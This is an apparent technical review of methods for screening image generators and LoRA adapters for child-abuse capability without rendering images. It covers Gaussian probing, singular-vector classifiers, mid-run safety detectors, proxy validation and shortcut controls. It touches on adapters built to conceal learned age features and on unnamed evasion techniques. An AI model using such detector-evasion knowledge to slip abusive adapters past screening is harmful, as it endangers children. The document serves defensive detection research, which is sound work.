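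Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, applied the method to SDXL Turbo, a version of SDXL that can produce an image in one step. They ran 1.5 million prompts and collected 384 million vectors for each of four blocks. Their autoencoders had 5,120 features, and the best kept 160 active at a time. One block's features mostly concerned composition, another's concerned details, and a third's concerned colour and style. The autoencoders also worked on ordinary SDXL without further training, and the team trained another for a version of FLUX.1. *D-Scope* (2026) extends the method to diffusion transformers more generally.

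Tinaz and colleagues trained separate autoencoders for the beginning, middle and end of a denoising run. To label the features, they generated images from 40,000 prompts, had vision software outline and name the objects, and gave a feature an object's name if the region where the feature was active and the object's outline had an intersection over union above 0.5. These labels allowed them to predict the image's layout at the first step.

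That labelling procedure is the main obstacle. Kale and colleagues point out that most concept-based methods of explaining image models need to access or generate images to identify the features. A tester could label features for each lawful component by running noised photographs through the denoiser. A feature specific to the prohibited combination would remain unlabelled, because nobody outside law enforcement may produce the pictures that activate it most strongly. Failing to find such a feature would also be weak evidence that the model lacks the capability, since *D-Scope* cites research in which autoencoders trained on the same data learned different features.

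### A worked test with blond hair and eyeglasses

The pair from Kale and colleagues' experiment shows what probes trained on separate components can establish. Suppose a tester has a U-Net model and can decode every picture.

The tester trains a linear probe for hair color on portraits of blond and dark-haired people without eyeglasses, and a second linear probe for eyeglasses on different portraits, all of dark-haired people, so neither set includes a blond person in eyeglasses. Both probes read the mid-block activations at step 20 of 50, averaged over positions. The tester then generates 200 portraits for each of four prompts, using the same 200 starting noises for each prompt, and averages the probes' pre-sigmoid scores.

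An additive model assumes that each attribute changes the activation by a fixed amount, whatever else is in the picture. For a linear probe, this gives

s(both) = s(blond) + s(eyeglasses) − s(neither)

| Portraits | Hair probe | Eyeglasses probe |
|---|---|---|
| Neither attribute | −2.0 | −2.2 |
| Blond hair only | 1.8 | −2.4 |
| Eyeglasses only | −2.1 | 1.9 |
| Both, additive prediction | 1.7 | 1.7 |
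| Both, observed | 1.6 | 0.9 |

The hair prediction is 1.8 − 2.1 + 2.0 = 1.7, and the eyeglasses prediction is −2.4 + 1.9 + 2.2 = 1.7. Both observed scores are above zero, so the probes still detect their concepts in a combination that was in neither probe's training data. But the eyeglasses score is 0.8 lower than predicted.

Decoding the pictures explains some of the gap. Of the 200 portraits, 150 show a blond person in eyeglasses, and their average eyeglasses score is 1.2. The other 50 have no eyeglasses and average 0.0, which accounts for 0.3 of the gap. Portraits from the "blond hair only" prompt also have no eyeglasses, yet they score −2.4. This is a flaw in the probe, which must be responding partly to the word "eyeglasses" in the prompt.

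The remaining 0.5 could mean that the model represents eyeglasses more weakly on blond people. It could also be a side effect of normalization layers, which rescale activations and can make one attribute look weaker when another is present. The scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

The close match for hair needs checking too. *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing* (2020) found that in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, gender expression is easier for a classifier to learn than blond hair. A hair probe trained on such pictures might partly detect women, and would then score a dark-haired woman in eyeglasses too high. The tester should balance men and women in every group and run the test again.

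Even a perfect match would not show that the model represents the two concepts jointly, because a blond person standing next to a dark-haired person in eyeglasses would score high on both probes, like the owl beside a pair of eyeglasses. A tester could lawfully calculate the additive prediction for the prohibited pair, since it requires no combined run. But the result would be high for any model that represents both components, so it would provide no new evidence about their combination.

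To test for binding, the tester generates scenes with one blond person, one dark-haired person and one pair of eyeglasses. The blond person wears the eyeglasses in half of the scenes. Every scene contains the same attributes, so the additive model predicts an AUROC of 0.5 for any linear probe on the averaged activations. The tester then trains a third probe to predict whether two attributes belong to the same person, using similar scenes with hats, beards and scarves, and applies it to hair and eyeglasses.

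An AUROC of 0.88 would be good evidence of a joint representation, provided that the probe's score matches the image in runs where the model put the eyeglasses on the wrong person. Otherwise the probe may be detecting the binding from the prompt. An AUROC near 0.5 would be harder to interpret, because the model might bind both pairs correctly but encode "hat on a bearded person" and "eyeglasses on a blond person" along unrelated directions, so a probe trained on one would fail on the other.

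For the prohibited pair, the tester could still train the third probe on harmless scenes. But they could not lawfully generate the combined runs needed to apply the probe, or decode images to check whether it was detecting the prompt.

### Detectors that stop a run midway

Several research teams have built probes that monitor a generator as it runs and stop it if the image is becoming unsafe. In *Seeing It Before It Happens*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) used a five-layer network to classify the noise predicted by Stable Diffusion 1.5 at step 5 of 50, with an average accuracy of 92.45%.

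The detector's training labels came from the source of each prompt, so this figure does not measure how well the detector predicts the finished picture. 1,400 prompts from a collection called I2P counted as unsafe, and 1,400 ordinary photo captions counted as safe. But when Liu and colleagues generated images from I2P prompts with SDXL, only about 32% of the images were unsafe. A detector could do well on such labels by recognizing the style of the prompts. The Wukong detector's labels came from the images, so its results are better evidence that activations predict content.

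*FlowGuard* (2026) instead trains a classifier on rough images decoded during denoising, and the method works across nine generators. Yang, Pan and colleagues found that ordinary image classifiers perform close to chance on half-denoised pictures. To make the training images, they replaced each model's image decoder with a simple linear one and filtered out some of the noise. A linear decoder fitted to only 100 latent-image pairs could produce recognizable 128×128-pixel pictures. The linear decoder makes the method fast, but it still renders images, so the method is unsuitable for a tester who must not render anything.

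All three detectors run only after someone has requested a picture and the generator has started to make it. This is reasonable for a company that filters its users' requests, because the user chose the prompt and the company is trying to prevent the result. A tester using one to find out whether a model can produce CSAM would have to submit the prohibited request themselves, which could be an attempted offence even if the run stopped at step 5 or 10.

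Training raises the same difficulty. Wukong and FlowGuard learned from labelled runs that continued to a finished image, and a detector specific to CSAM would need such runs as positive examples. Training on lawful adult content avoids this, but gives the detector no examples from which to learn the difference between an adult and a child.

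## Screening fine-tuned adapters without producing images

A tester can screen an adapter without requesting any images. Testers usually want to know whether someone trained the adapter directly on the prohibited category, which is a narrower question than whether the model is capable of producing prohibited output. If someone did, the adapted model belongs in Category 2c. If not, the base model may still be able to combine the two concepts on its own.

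### Gaussian probing

Suriyakumar and colleagues, who work at MIT, Boston University and Thorn, developed Gaussian probing to answer this question. The tester loads the adapter into its base model and starts the denoiser on arrays of random numbers from a Gaussian distribution, the same kind of noise that begins an ordinary run. There is no prompt. At every step the program copies the activations of a chosen layer, and the tester averages them over all steps and noise arrays:

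Ψ(Δ) = (1/mT) · Σᵢ Σₜ hₜ(Δ; νᵢ)

Here Δ is the adapter's weight change, νᵢ is one of m noise arrays, and hₜ is the layer's activation at step t of T. In the controlled experiments, m was 1,024 and T was 30. Each adapter yields one vector per layer, and a linear classifier learns to sort these vectors into categories.

The averaging makes a small, consistent effect visible. Suppose a layer has a single channel, and two noise arrays produce values of 0.9 and −0.7 in the base model, which average 0.1. A watercolour adapter that adds 0.3 to every run produces 1.2 and −0.4, which average 0.4. In a single run, the 0.3 shift is small compared with the variation between noise arrays. But Suriyakumar and colleagues gave every adapter the same noise, so this variation was much the same for all of them. Sharing the noise was not essential, because classifiers could not distinguish averages over different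 sets of noise arrays.

The case for a linear classifier rests on local linearity. An adapter usually changes the weights only slightly, and for a small change the activation responds almost in proportion:

h(Δ; ν) ≈ h(0; ν) + J(ν)·Δ

where J(ν) contains the derivatives of the activation with respect to the weights. Averaging over the noise gives Ψ(Δ) ≈ Ψ(0) + J̄·Δ. The first term is the same for every adapter on a given base model, so two adapters differ only through J̄·Δ. If training on watercolours tends to push the weights in ways that have a common effect on the activations, all watercolour adapters shift Ψ in roughly the same direction, and a weighted sum can detect the shift. For an adapter that changes the weights a lot, the approximation may fail. The classifier can still work in that case, but the argument no longer explains why.

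Suriyakumar and colleagues also prove that the average converges as the number of noise arrays grows, and that a suitable classifier then becomes correct if a clear margin separates the categories. The proof assumes this margin, so only experiments can show whether abuse-specialized adapters are separable.

For Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, the researchers started by reading the mid-block, then added layers from other parts of the U-Net. For FLUX.1-dev, they read one layer from each third of the transformer, handling text and image tokens separately. No single U-Net layer was best on every measure. Combining the layers' classifiers improved the results, and the method of combining them made little difference.

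Similar methods in other fields usually optimize the inputs to separate the categories as well as possible. Suriyakumar and colleagues decided against this because optimized inputs might lead the model to generate CSAM, and searching for them might count as intent to generate it. They used random noise instead, which is less efficient but isn't selected for any content.

### How far the denoising runs

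The legal risk depends partly on how close these runs come to a finished latent. The paper describes 30 steps with a deterministic solver (the procedure that computes each latent from the one before) and no decoding. This sounds like a complete denoising run without the decoder, which is how Africa and colleagues interpreted it when they repeated the method with an empty prompt and a full 30-step trajectory. However, in *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, an article from MIT's news office, Zewe quotes Suriyakumar as saying, "We never run the model all the way to the end".

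The two accounts are compatible if "the end" means the decoded picture. The last pass may instead stop early. According to the paper, the program records activations during passes that go only as far as the layers of interest. If the final pass stops there, the denoiser never makes its last prediction, so the finished latent never exists. Neither account gives the noise level at which the run stops, so we can confidently describe it only as "30 steps without decoding".

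An adapter trained heavily on one kind of picture can pull the model towards such pictures even when the prompt is empty, so the last latents from an abuse-specialized adapter might count as data convertible into an illegal image. It would therefore be prudent to overwrite each latent as soon as the next one exists, and to test on harmless adapters whether the first half of the run is enough for accurate screening.

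### Tests on lawful adapters

In a controlled study, Suriyakumar and colleagues trained 1,000 adapters on ordinary pictures and 1,000 on adult sexual content. They first removed anything from the adult datasets that Thorn's detection software flagged as possible CSAM. They chose each adapter's training settings at random, with ranks from 4 to 256, 1 to 1,000 training steps, and 1 to 1,000 images. This prevented a classifier from succeeding just by recognizing settings typical of adult-content adapters.

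Suriyakumar and colleagues compared Gaussian probing with a classifier applied directly to the adapter's weights after compressing them with a random projection. Both methods separated the classes almost perfectly in ordinary cross-validation, which is surprising because some adapters had trained for only one step. The researchers treat this performance as an upper limit for adapters in circulation, because those differ in base checkpoint, training software and many other ways.

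A harder test used one ordinary dataset and one adult dataset that had been entirely excluded from training. Both methods still did well. The raw weights generalized better on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX.1-dev, and Gaussian probing did better on SDXL.

To find out what each method had detected, the researchers trained classifiers to tell pairs of datasets apart. A method for detecting sexual content should separate an ordinary dataset from an adult one, but not two ordinary datasets or two adult ones. Gaussian probing did this on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX.1-dev, with AUROC near 0.5 within a class and high across classes. On SDXL, it also appeared to use some information about the particular dataset. Classifiers using the raw weights could separate almost any two datasets.

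Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that Gaussian probing relies on the right signal and that the advantage of raw weights comes from artifacts. The first conclusion is well supported for two of the three models. The second is less certain, because a representation can contain both dataset identity and content, and a classifier trained to find adult content may use only the content. Knowing which dataset an adapter came from also helps little when the test datasets are new.

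A further experiment gives better evidence against the raw weights. The researchers collected SDXL adapters from a public sharing platform and found that those for adult content had a median rank of 64, compared with 32 for the others, and a higher median learning rate. Both tend to produce larger weight changes. A classifier that received only the size of each layer's change did about as well as the one that read the projected weights, which suggests that the latter was using size as a shortcut. The researchers then tested both methods on copies of the adapters that they had rescaled to remove differences in size:

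| | AUROC, original adapters | AUROC, rescaled adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 0.920 | 0.832 |
| Gaussian probing | 0.924 | 0.943 |

The confidence interval for the raw weights widened from ±0.012 to ±0.095, so the size of the fall is uncertain. Gaussian probing showed no loss.

The adapter counts in this experiment are inconsistent. The paper gives a total of 1,118, but its counts of 493 ordinary and 525 adult adapters add up to 1,018. Its table of training settings covers at least 508 and 547, respectively. The conference listing contains only the abstract, so it does not resolve the discrepancy. A discrepancy of this size is unlikely to change the AUROC much.

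### Adapters specialized for CSAM

The most important experiment used real abuse-specialized adapters. Authorized entities held these adapters throughout, and Suriyakumar and colleagues never possessed them or handled any abuse images. For comparison, the team took ordinary and adult-content adapters from the public platform. The paper's wording leaves unclear whether there were around 1,000 adapters in total or per class. A linear classifier assigned each adapter to one of the three categories.

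| | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse-specialized adapters | 18 | 34 | 74 |
| Noise arrays per adapter | 512 | 512 | 4 |
| Recall | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ordinary adapters wrongly flagged | Under 1% | Under 1% | 4.21% |

Gaussian probing detected every abuse-specialized adapter on all three base models. Using the raw weights instead worked much worse, with AUROC between 0.68 and 0.87 for detecting CSAM specialization. The weights have far more dimensions than there were training examples.

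The error rates for adult-content adapters are less clear. According to the paper's text, the classifier flagged 1.90% of them on FLUX.1-dev, but a figure caption gives a range of 2% to 4% without naming a model. Both can be correct if the 4% comes from one of the other two models, but the paper may also have swapped the two FLUX.1-dev figures. The difference matters because a flag on an ordinary adapter is almost certainly a mistake, whereas Suriyakumar and colleagues point out that a flagged adult adapter may really have been trained on some CSAM.

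Zewe's article describes the method as 100 percent accurate at identifying these adapters. That figure refers to recall, so some of the adapters the method flags may not be abusive, and on a large platform even a low false positive rate produces many false alarms. With only 18 to 74 positives per model, the method could also still miss some adapters in practice, despite perfect recall in the sample.

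The two groups of adapters came from different sources, which might have made them easier to tell apart. If the abuse-specialized adapters shared a training practice that is rare on the public platform, a classifier could have learned to detect that practice instead of the content. The poor results from the raw weights count somewhat against this, because classifiers using raw weights readily detected training practices in the earlier experiment. But the raw weights may have given poor results here only because there were so few examples. A proper test would need abuse-specialized adapters from at least two independent sources, with one source left out of training.

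Suriyakumar and colleagues present the result as evidence of separability under their data conditions and do not claim near-perfect detection in deployment. Their caution seems right, but the result deserves more weight than any proxy experiment because no other result in this area includes the prohibited category itself.

### Reading the weights directly

The raw weights may have done badly because of how the classifier received them. Any matrix can be written as a sum of simple pieces, called its singular value decomposition:

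ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The u and v vectors have length 1, and the singular values σ run from largest to smallest. For an input x, the first piece adds σ₁(v₁·x)u₁ to the layer's output. The right singular vector v₁ therefore determines which inputs activate this piece, and the left singular vector u₁ is the direction it adds to the output.

For example, if a weight change has rows (3, 0) and (4, 0), an input of (1, 0) adds (3, 4) to the output, and an input of (0, 1) adds nothing. So v₁ is (1, 0), σ₁ is 5 and u₁ is (0.6, 0.8). Doubling the adapter's strength doubles σ₁ but leaves u₁ the same.

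The decomposition also removes an ambiguity in LoRA files, where different factors B and A can have the same product. In *W2T*, Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.4 on subsets of celebrity portraits and tried to predict facial attributes of the training pictures from the adapters alone. Three ordinary networks that read the factors as stored reached AUROCs of only 0.49 to 0.61. A network given the singular value decomposition reached 0.90, and so did one whose architecture accounts for the ambiguity.

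The calculation takes little compute because it doesn't require the full matrix. For a rank-16 adapter on a layer 3,072 numbers wide, the program factorizes B and A separately, then decomposes only a 16-by-16 matrix.

Some attributes correspond to simple directions in an adapter's weights. In *Adapters as Data*, Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues (2026) drew on a collection of 64,974 adapters, each trained on one synthetic face. They fitted a direction for each facial attribute, mostly in a compressed version of the weights. These directions ranked held-out adapters most accurately for attributes such as eyeglasses and gender, and much less accurately for oval faces. The held-out scores are probably too high, because the collection contains only 9,256 distinct faces and adapters for the same face could appear in both training and test sets.

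### Leading singular vectors and the age proxy

Africa and colleagues built a screening method on u₁ that doesn't run the image model. For each adapter, they compute u₁ at every cross-attention layer the group of adapters shares and join the vectors into one list. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, this covers 16 matrices and gives 12,480 numbers. A simple classifier then uses the list to predict what the adapter was trained on.

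They chose the left vector because it represents what the adapter contributes to the denoiser. In an idealized adapter that has learned one subject, the weight change is γwaᵀ, where a is the cue that activates it, w is the direction for the subject and γ is the strength. The leading left singular vector, u₁, is then w up to sign and length, whatever the cue or strength. Real adapters only approximate this model, but u₁ remains close to w if the other changes are small compared with the subject's.

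The experiments support the choice of u₁. On a benchmark of 957 harmless adapters, u₁ alone reached an AUROC of 0.979, compared with 0.822 for v₁ and 0.850 for the size of each layer's change. Adding the second and third left vectors raised the AUROC only to 0.985.

Of the 957 adapters, 300 were trained on faces, 300 on plants or animals grouped by genus, and the rest on birds, scenes, objects, textures and land cover. Each adapter learned a single concept, and the researchers varied the training settings at random. Classifiers could identify the subject from u₁ but not the rank, learning rate or optimizer, for which AUROC stayed between 0.43 and 0.55.

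Most subjects in this benchmark had their own dataset, so a classifier could partly be recognizing the dataset. Africa and colleagues tested this with birds, which appeared in two independent collections. A detector whose training data included birds from only one collection reached an AUROC of 0.77 or 0.85 on birds from the other, depending on which collection was used for training. With both in the training data, it reached 0.957. The detector therefore gets much of its signal from the subject and some from the source, so testers should expect a similar drop in AUROC on adapters from an unfamiliar source.

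The researchers used age as a proxy for the child-related part of CSAM. They trained adapters on synthetic faces of children, youths or adults, all from the same dataset. A classifier on u₁ distinguished the three groups with an AUROC of 0.993. Because the faces shared a dataset, the classifier could not have succeeded by telling datasets apart, but it remains unclear how well an age detector would work on photographs or drawings from elsewhere. For adapters trained on mixed ages, the detector's score for "child" rose with the share of children's faces.

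A useful detector must also give low-confidence predictions for adapters unrelated to age. Africa and colleagues applied the age detector to 627 harmless adapters for other subjects. With three age groups, complete uncertainty means a probability of 0.333 for each. The average probability for the most likely group was 0.367, and no adapter exceeded 0.7. The same was true of 100 adapters trained on particular people without age labels, so the detector did not give high-confidence predictions for faces in general.

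A method that looks for unusual adapters without any labels failed to detect the age adapters (AUROC 0.49), although it flagged textures and scenes as new with AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.92. A tester who wants to detect a particular attribute has to train a detector for it.

The tests included no sexual content, so nobody knows how the age detector behaves on adapters for adult pornography. These are the most important negatives to test, because many feature young adults, whose ages uploaders may describe misleadingly.

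The detector remained accurate when the researchers altered the weights. Its AUROC was 0.992 on clean adapters, stayed the same when they rescaled the weights or reduced their precision, and fell only to 0.971 under the strongest random noise. On adapters built to conceal what they had learned about age, it averaged 0.83 over the three groups and reached 0.96 for children. Africa and colleagues compare the 0.83 with a chance level of 0.33, but chance for an AUROC is 0.5, so the margin is smaller than they suggest. They also found two evasion techniques that worked moderately well but withheld the details, so the published robustness results are incomplete.

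### Methods that need images of the target

Gaussian probing was not the first attempt to audit adapted models without generating pictures. Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *What Lurks Within?*, introduced Prompt-Agnostic Image-Free Auditing, or PAIA, which measures how well a model removes noise from pictures of a given concept. The tester adds known noise ε to an example picture, asks both the adapted model and its base to predict the noise, and compares their errors:

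‖ε_adapted − ε‖² − ‖ε_base − ε‖²

If the adapter has learned the concept, its error should be lower than the base model's. For instance, an adapter for a cartoon character might reduce the error on pictures of that character from 0.12 to 0.09, a difference of −0.03, while its error on other characters stays at 0.12 or rises slightly. PAIA estimates the normal range of differences from 100 pictures of unrelated concepts and flags a concept whose difference falls outside that range. To reduce the influence of the prompt, it uses the base model's cross-attention weights at the noisier steps, where the prompt has the most effect.

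The method works well for ordinary concepts. With ten pictures of the target, it was 92% accurate on celebrity adapters and on cartoon character adapters. The best of six methods that generate images reached 75% and 79%, respectively. Yuan and colleagues also report accuracy above 90% on 690 models from a public platform.

Most testers cannot use PAIA in the same way for CSAM because it would be illegal for them to hold pictures of the target. Replacing these with lawful pictures of each component would only show that the adapter had learned about children and about adult sexual content separately. A reporting hotline or police force that is allowed to hold such images might be able to use PAIA, since it generates no new ones, but nobody appears to have tested this.

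Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models*, note that PAIA is also limited to checking concepts named in advance. Their own method can find undisclosed concepts, but it generates images to confirm its candidates, so it cannot be used here. Budd, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models*, propose a framework that avoids images by combining several kinds of internal evidence, including embeddings and parameters. They leave controlled experiments to future work.

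### Activations or weights

Africa and colleagues compared u₁ with Gaussian probing on the same harmless adapters:

| Task | u₁, AUROC | Gaussian probing, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Three age groups | 0.993 | 0.967 |
| Plant and animal genera | 0.987 | 0.860 |
| Seven subjects | 0.976 | 0.986 |

Gaussian probing did better on birds, scenes and textures, and u₁ did better on age, genera, objects and land cover. The comparison is slightly unfair to Gaussian probing, because Africa and colleagues read only the mid-block, whereas Suriyakumar and colleagues got better results by combining layers.

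The two methods also make partly different mistakes. Africa and colleagues combined them in several ways on 860 adapters with both readings and reached AUROCs of 0.993 to 0.995. Balanced accuracy, the average recall over the seven subjects, rose from 0.743 for u₁ and 0.816 for Gaussian probing to about 0.90. This gain is substantial, but it looks smaller in the AUROCs because they were already close to 1.

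Gaussian probing takes much more computation than reading u₁. With 512 noise arrays and 30 steps, it needs 15,360 passes through the denoiser for each adapter, about as many as generating 300 pictures at 50 steps each. In the FLUX.1-dev experiment, it detected every abuse-specialized adapter with only four noise arrays, or 120 passes. A platform might therefore need far fewer than 512, although FLUX.1-dev also had the highest reported rate of false alarms on ordinary adapters. Reading u₁ takes only linear algebra on an ordinary processor, so a platform could apply it to every upload.

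Reading the weights also carries less legal risk. Both methods require the tester to hold the suspect file, but computing u₁ does not produce latents whose legal status a court might question.

The two methods' data requirements differ less than the studies suggest. Suriyakumar and colleagues needed authorized entities to supply abuse-specialized adapters, while Africa and colleagues trained only on harmless ones, but both Gaussian probing and u₁ can work with either kind. An authorized entity could compute u₁ for its adapters and train a classifier on the results, and Africa and colleagues have already trained Gaussian probing on ages and genera. u₁ also works with few examples, with an AUROC of about 0.87 for three adapters per subject, levelling off near 0.97 with 80.

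Coverage is a bigger problem for u₁. Some adapters change only the text encoder, and readings from the U-Net miss them. In the controlled study on Stable Diffusion 1.5, adding activations from the text encoder raised the recall of Gaussian probing by 28 percentage points. This is plausible because the researchers chose at random whether each adapter would change the text encoder, the denoiser or both, so about a third should have changed only the text encoder. The gains on SDXL and FLUX.1-dev were smaller. Africa and colleagues did not test u₁ on the text encoder. The same calculation would work on its weight matrices, but nobody has shown that the result identifies the subject.

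The standard version of u₁ also uses only attention layers. Africa and colleagues surveyed a collection of public adapters and found that about a fifth of those whose structure they could determine changed no attention layers. In a small experiment with 120 adapters, u₁ from the other layers identified four subjects with an AUROC of 0.998, which suggests that the method is easy to extend to these adapters. A screening system would need a separate detector for them, and, whichever method it uses, a separate detector for each base model.

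The methods differ most in what their classifiers have learned to recognize. An age detector responds to any adapter trained on images of children, including one made from lawful portraits for a picture book. The tester could add a second detector for adult sexual content, trained on lawful adapters, and flag only files that score high on both. But an adapter trained on a mixture of family portraits and adult pornography could also score high on both, even if none of its training images combined the two. Gaussian probing avoids this problem in the CSAM experiment because its positive examples came from adapters specialized for the combination. For now, a high u₁ score for "child" is a good reason to examine an adapter further, while a positive result from Gaussian probing trained on real cases is direct but limited evidence of specialization.

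## Validating a probe when no true positive may be produced

A tester with a probe for eyeglasses can decode the pictures and count how often the probe was right. Almost nobody may do that for the prohibited pair, so evidence that the probe works has to come from substitutes. The closer the test material is to the real target, the fewer people may use it.

| Rung | What the tester compares with the probe's scores | What success supports |
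|---|---|---|
| Harmless pairs | Finished pictures of a lawful combination | The method can detect a joint representation |
| Single components | Lawful images of each component | The probe recognizes both components and doesn't confuse them |
| Graded mixtures | The share of a concept in an adapter's training data | The score rises with the amount of the concept |
| Known positives | Adapters that an authorized body knows to be specialized for CSAM | The probe detects the prohibited category in adapters like these |
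| Lawful generation | What a model produces for an authorized tester | The score predicts real capability |

For base models, the ladder has no step between harmless substitutes and lawful generation. Authorized bodies hold adapters specialized for CSAM, which are known positives for Category 2c, but no one has published a collection of ordinary base models known to combine the two concepts on request (Category 2a). Suriyakumar and colleagues expect the shortage of labels to be worse for pretrained models than for adapters.

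### Choosing a harmless pair

A result on a proxy carries over only if the conditions that made the probe work there also hold for the target.

One condition is how rare the pair is in the training data. A model that saw thousands of pictures of a combination may have learned it as a single pattern, while a model that saw none has to assemble it from parts. A probe that detects the learned pattern could miss the assembled one. Kale and colleagues left every blond person in eyeglasses out of their training sets, so their models had to assemble that pair from parts. Children wearing glasses, the proxy in the filtering study by Creţu and colleagues, are common in ordinary photographs, and the filter presumably missed some of them. A tester usually can't find out how many examples of CSAM a model saw, so it is safer to test several pairs, ranging from absent to common in the training data, and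 check whether the probe's accuracy depends on frequency.

The proxy should also involve the same kind of binding. Eyeglasses occupy a small, predictable part of a face, whereas age affects the whole figure, and "sexually explicit conduct" describes an activity, which involves posture and sometimes a relation between people. A closer harmless match would be an elderly person skateboarding, which is rare and joins an age group to an activity. It also has an obvious difficult negative in an elderly person watching a young skateboarder. A probe that succeeds with eyeglasses but fails with skateboarding may detect only accessories.

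Pairing a subject with a setting is too easy a test of whether a model can combine concepts. In a variation on their Pokémon experiment, Creţu and colleagues fine-tuned the denoiser on the character under a scrambled name. The model could then consistently depict the character in a forest but not wearing glasses. A tester who used only subject-and-setting pairs as proxies would have overestimated the model's ability.

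Creţu and colleagues' main concern about their proxy is its visual complexity. Their study covered only images with visible faces and did not cover poses. Many images showed no body, and any bodies were clothed. They chose glasses on the hypothesis that adding them to a child resembles the way CSAM combines concepts, but they acknowledge that they cannot confirm this because generating CSAM is illegal where they work. A more complex proxy might also require a larger training set for even the unfiltered model to draw it.

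These doubts are more serious for a probe than for the filtering study. Creţu and colleagues compared filtered models with unfiltered ones, and that comparison may roughly hold even if the absolute numbers don't. A probe trained on portraits may depend on a face being in the picture, and would then fail completely on pictures without one.

The last condition is that the test concept should have the same filtering history as the prohibited one. Developers remove adult content from training data, and some try to erase concepts from the finished model, but they don't do this to skateboarding. Erasure might stop a model from drawing a concept while leaving much of its internal representation in place. A probe validated only on untouched concepts would then give a high score for something the model can no longer draw. The tester can check for this by applying the developer's filtering or erasure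 method to skateboarding in a copy of the model and seeing whether the probe's scores still match the pictures. Creţu and colleagues' models partly meet this condition, because the filter removed most of the children but was not meant to remove glasses.

No single harmless pair will match the prohibited pair in every respect, so a tester needs many. The tester should choose them before seeing any results, train the probe on all but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each pair. If the pairs are independent and the probe succeeds on all 20 of them, for example, the tester can be 95% confident that it would succeed on at least 86% of pairs chosen in the same way. No confidence interval covers the step to the prohibited pair, which was not chosen that way, so the case for transfer depends on how closely the harmless pairs resemble it.

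Even for harmless pairs, the correct label can be uncertain. Creţu and colleagues found that raters did not always agree on whether a picture showed a child wearing glasses. If 10% of the labels in each group are wrong, a perfect probe will have a measured AUROC of only 0.90. For a proxy, a good image classifier applied to the finished pictures can provide a useful upper bound for comparison, which Belinkov calls a skyline. If that classifier reaches 0.91 against the same labels, a probe that reaches 0.89 has little room to improve.

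### Components and mixtures

Tests on single components are simple, but testers should run each probe on the other component's content. The child probe should score low on adult sexual content, and the sexual-content probe should score low on ordinary pictures of children. If the child probe responds even slightly to sexual content, a model can score high on both probes without representing any child. Passing these tests shows that the probes measure different things, but provides no evidence about the two concepts in combination.

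Graded mixtures test whether a score tracks the amount of a concept as well as its presence. Africa and colleagues trained 270 adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on mixtures of adults' and children's faces, with 30 adapters at each of nine levels from 10% to 90% children. They then applied their u₁ age detector, which had learned only from adapters each trained on a single age group. The detector's probability for "child" rose steadily with the share of children. The rank correlation between the two was 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect match in order. The average score crossed the decision midpoint at about 55% children.

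The test shows that the detector responds sensibly to adapters between its training examples. Africa and colleagues call this direct evidence that a detector trained on harmless proxies can generalize towards the target, which seems too strong. The scale contains no sexual content, and it ends at a lawful adapter, trained entirely on children's faces, that was already in the detector's training data. They say in their limitations section that their results do not guarantee generalization to adapters that combine children with sexual content.

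An adapter trained on 30% children would usually fall below the midpoint, so a threshold there would miss many adapters in which children are a minority. Including mixtures in the training data might help. In a separate experiment with 90 adapters, Africa and colleagues mixed faces into unrelated content. They could distinguish the mixed adapters from pure ones with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.88 when faces made up only 5% to 10% of the pictures. However, detecting faces among other subjects is easier than detecting children among adults.

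A different kind of mixture could test combination directly. Suppose every adapter has 100 training pictures, with 50 showing an elderly person and 50 showing someone skateboarding. For the first adapter, no picture shows both. For the others, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 pictures show an elderly skateboarder, and pictures of unrelated subjects bring the total back to 100. Because the amount of each component stays the same, a detector that only adds two component scores should give every adapter about the same result, while a detector of the combination should give higher scores as the number of elderly skateboarders increases. The tester can decode pictures from each adapter to confirm what it learned.

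### Ruling out shortcuts

A probe can pass all these tests by detecting something that merely accompanies the concept. For adapters, Suriyakumar and colleagues distinguish traces of the training process, peculiarities of the dataset, and the content itself. Only the content should count, because the other two can change without affecting what the adapter generates.

The simplest control is to shuffle the labels and retrain the probe. With no real relation left to learn, the held-out AUROC should be about 0.5. When Africa and colleagues did this on their seven-subject benchmark, the AUROC fell from 0.976 to 0.500. This rules out errors in the procedure, such as test examples leaking into training, but not a shortcut based on the dataset or training settings, because shuffling also breaks their link to the labels.

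Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a more informative control for language models. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn such a task only by memorizing which word has which label. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task:

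| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The larger probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the control task, so its slightly better result is not evidence that the model represents more. Dropout, a common way to reduce overfitting, did not reliably solve the problem. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced accuracy.

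Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes on the first layer of Hewitt and Liang's model were slightly more accurate than those on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). A tester who chooses a layer by accuracy on harmless concepts should therefore check selectivity too.

Belinkov points out that control tasks suit properties of single words and are harder to apply elsewhere. Images have no vocabulary, so the tester can assign random labels to groups of images instead. For portraits, this means giving each person a random label, training the probe on half of that person's pictures and testing it on the rest. Suppose a probe reaches an AUROC of 0.95 for eyeglasses and 0.90 for the random labels. The probe then recognizes individuals so well that the eyeglasses result means little, unless the portraits in the eyeglasses test show people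 who were not in the training set.

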